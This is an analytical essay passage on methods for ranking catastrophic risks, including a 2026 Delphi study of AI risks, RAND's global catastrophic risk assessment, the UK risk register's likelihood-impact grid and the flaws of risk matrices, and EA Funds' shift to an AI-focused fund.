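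*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. The 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, so most of what the experts called catastrophic would not be existential.

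They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With precautions | Share of that chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
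| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |

Three risks tie for first place on severity, although the experts thought competitive dynamics clearly less likely to cause a catastrophe than the other two. Such ties are possible because the average treats the steps between levels as equal, even though "substantial" harm covers up to 99 casualties and "severe" harm up to a million deaths. For example, a risk with a 25% chance of a catastrophe (5) and a 75% chance of substantial harm (3) averages 3.5. A risk with a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm (4) has the same average, despite having no chance of a catastrophe.

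The chances of catastrophe are more useful for ranking, but they are also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap considerably.

The categories also overlap. According to the study, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could plausibly count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics is a risk factor in which companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems, and other categories already cover the harm from those systems.

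It is also unclear what an expert should count when estimating the danger of a factor. The chance that the century contains both W, the invented war, and an existential catastrophe is 5.9% (a third of 17.7%). But preventing the war would lower total risk by only 2.3 percentage points, because most of those catastrophes would have happened anyway. W ranks above B on the first figure but below B on the second.

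Adding the 24 probabilities together would not give a valid combined probability. The experts gave at least 10% to 18 of the risks and more than 5% to the others. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 would be at least about 89%. If they overlap heavily, the figure could be far lower, though not below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The experts weren't asked for a combined probability, and the study includes a warning against inferring a high one.

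The experts rated severity only in fields they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. A risk could rank higher just because the specialists in its field were unusually pessimistic. In a separate question, all the experts saw all the risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralisation came second. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity. Having every expert choose from the same list reduces the effect of differing pessimism, but they may know little about some of the risks they are judging.

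The study did not include a question about how tractable the risks were. Using the last column of the table as a substitute would favour competitive dynamics, but the larger falls could reflect tractability, precautions already under way, or simply more room to fall. The experts may also have imagined different precautions, and nobody estimated their cost. If the cost were the same for every risk, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics would be tied again, because the chance of catastrophe falls by nearly 10 points for each. If restraining a race between countries cost ten times as much, competitive dynamics would rank far lower.

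The study ranks the risks by how dangerous they seem, as its text makes clear, although its title uses the word "prioritization". It cites ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, which recommends spending effort in proportion to expected harm. This advice is close to Ord's principle of proportionality and has the same weakness when tractability varies.

### An American assessment without an order

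In 2022, the US Congress asked for an assessment of six possible sources of global catastrophe. RAND, a research organisation, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), describes each hazard's worst consequences, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence, but doesn't rank the hazards. Its summary of likelihoods shows that ranking them would be hard.

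| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Supervolcano | A supereruption about once in 15,000 years |
| Asteroid or comet | An impact with global devastation about once in 10 million years |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of more than 4°C |
| Pandemic | Raised by human behaviour, while science may make outbreaks less severe |
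| AI | Deeply uncertain |

Only the first two rows are easy to compare. They imply a chance per century of about 0.67% for a supereruption and 0.001% for a large impact. But Willis and colleagues mention possible human extinction for the impact but not for the eruption, so ranking even these two requires an estimate of how likely each event is to kill everyone.

They don't rely on probabilities because the evidence is too thin for several of the risks, and would remain so even after a systematic survey of experts. They also argue that the six hazards arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They prefer to describe how each catastrophe could unfold, which helps planners see where to intervene.

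Their assessment contains much of the information a ranking needs, but in words rather than numbers. They list possible measures to prevent each hazard, interrupt it, reduce its effects and help people recover. They report that nobody knows a credible way to prevent a supereruption. They also identify forces that affect several risks at once, such as the state of global governance. A reader could use these as rough information about tractability and risk factors, but would have to supply the size of each risk and most of the spending figures.

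Roger Pielke Jr. (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, made his own summary table from the assessment. He praised the work and pointed out that it doesn't identify climate change as an existential risk, which is a useful conclusion that didn't require exact probabilities.

Willis and colleagues plot each hazard by how widely its effects would spread and how good the evidence is, rather than ranking the hazards. They recommend making plans where the evidence is adequate, funding research where it isn't, and adapting to uncertainties that research can't remove. This is sensible, but a government that acted only on the first recommendation would plan for asteroids before AI because astronomers have better data. The quality of the evidence is useful for choosing what kind of work to do next, but is little help in deciding how much money each risk should get.

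### The British grid

The UK government compares risks on a common scale. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials place each of the register's acute risks on a grid, scoring its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people's welfare, the economy and the environment.

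The grid gives a partial order. A pandemic and a failure of the water supply share the highest position, with catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5% to 25%, and BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) describes them as the most severe risks the country faces. The grid also gives no clear order when one risk is more likely and another would do more harm.

The government's grid is unsuitable for ranking existential risks, partly because officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population develops symptoms. The excluded extremes are the cases that could end civilisation, so a pandemic's high position on the grid doesn't measure its existential risk.

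AI doesn't appear on the grid as a risk of its own. The government treats it as a chronic risk, one that does gradual damage over many years, and assesses it, like climate change, by a separate method. The government does consider how AI could worsen acute risks such as cyberattacks. A sudden catastrophe caused by AI itself doesn't fit well into either category.

The likelihoods also cover two years for malicious acts but five years for everything else, because malicious threats change faster. For example, an attack with a 4% chance of happening within two years scores 3 for likelihood, while an accident with the same yearly rate has a 9.7% chance of happening within five years and scores 4. Comparing their likelihoods requires converting them to the same period first.

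The grid leaves out the cost of prevention and how much others already spend. This matters less for its main purpose, helping organisations prepare for emergencies, than it would for a donor. If the same likelihood bands applied to a whole century, A would score 4 for likelihood, B would score 3 and C would score 2, and all three would score 5 for impact. They would rank A, B, C, the same order as ranking them by size.

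### Faults of the risk matrix

This kind of grid is called a risk matrix, and companies use it widely. One fault is that very different risks can land in the same square. A 6% risk and a 24% risk both score 4 for likelihood on the British scale, although the second is four times as likely, a larger difference than the one between A and B. The impact scale has the same problem at the top, where a disaster that kills a hundred thousand people and one that kills everybody would both score 5. Every existential risk would therefore score 5 for impact, leaving only the five likelihood bands to separate them.

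Narrower bands would not help much while the estimates are so uncertain. Ord says his own estimates could be three times too high or too low. If the same is true of A's 10%, its true likelihood score could be 3, 4 or 5.

A matrix can also put a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix calls a risk "low" if both are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and impact 0.1 is then "medium", while a risk with 0.4 for both is "low", even though multiplying likelihood by impact gives 0.06 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains a proof by the risk analyst Tony Cox that matrices can make this error, and adds that a random order can be better than the matrix if likelihood tends to fall as impact rises.

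| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

X is more than twice as large as Y but gets the lower rating. If likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75, as they do here, every "low" risk is larger than every "medium" one. The matrix then ranks every such pair wrongly, while tossing a coin would rank about half of them correctly. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this error risk inversion and illustrates it with a fuel leak that damages the environment.

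This is a realistic problem for catastrophic risks because rarer disasters are often worse. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid that could devastate a city arrives about every hundred years, one that could devastate a country every 100,000 years, and one that could devastate the world every 10 million years.

When people turn the bands into a single score, some give the worst risks the highest numbers and others the lowest, and this choice can change the ranking. SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, reports this in a summary it published of a study of 30 papers that recommended risk matrices. Suppose a rare catastrophe scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, while a more common accident scores 3 and 2. Multiplying gives 5 and 6, so the accident ranks first. If 1 is the worst score instead of 5, the catastrophe gets 5 × 1 = 5 and the accident 3 × 4 = 12. A lower product now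 means a more serious risk, so the catastrophe ranks first.

Adding the scores avoids this reversal, because flipping both scales also flips the totals. Addition also suits the British likelihood scale, whose scores are roughly logarithmic because each boundary is five times the one below it. Adding them to an impact score would make sense if each step in impact were also a fivefold increase, but that is unlikely across seven different kinds of harm.

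A matrix is still useful for showing many risks on one page and for finding those that obviously need attention. A funder choosing between two risks with similar scores should compare the estimates behind those scores.

### A fund that narrowed to AI

A funder's choice of subject can look like a ranking even when the funder has not made one. In 2026, EA Funds, which gives grants on behalf of donors, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which launched in August according to Giving What We Can's donor page *Effective Altruism Funds*. The new fund doesn't currently support work on biological or nuclear risks unless that work also involves AI, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

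In its launch announcement, EA Funds says it left those risks out because it sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has limited expertise in them. The omission therefore doesn't necessarily mean that EA Funds ranks them far below AI. These are good reasons for one funder to specialise, but they would not justify every funder doing the same, since somebody with a background in biology might see opportunities that EA Funds misses.

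The old fund closed for different reasons. Caleb Parikh, who led it, writes in *Closing the LTFF* that he and the other managers had decided to step back, partly because they had other valuable work to do. Some of the grants that excited him most also created legal and reputational risks for the parent organisation. He wanted the new team to use a different name because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The old fund had already concentrated on AI for several years, so the scope changed less than one might assume from the new name.

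EA Funds' case for the new fund is mainly about timing. It cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37bn to $100bn a year to what people intend to give to charity, and it expects a shortage of organisations able to use the money well. Grants of $10,000 to $150,000 could help start some. The argument that early gifts lead to more work later is familiar and plausible, and it would equally support early grants for work on pandemics or nuclear war if people in those fields expected a similar increase in donations.

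Most of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, which has an explicit rule for combining judgements. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and in what proportion. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving. Unlike a single point person, this system lets funders with different views weight the same advice differently. However, the rule combines people's rankings, not the frameworks behind them, so each evaluator still has to decide how much to count a project's tractability or how soon a risk might arise.
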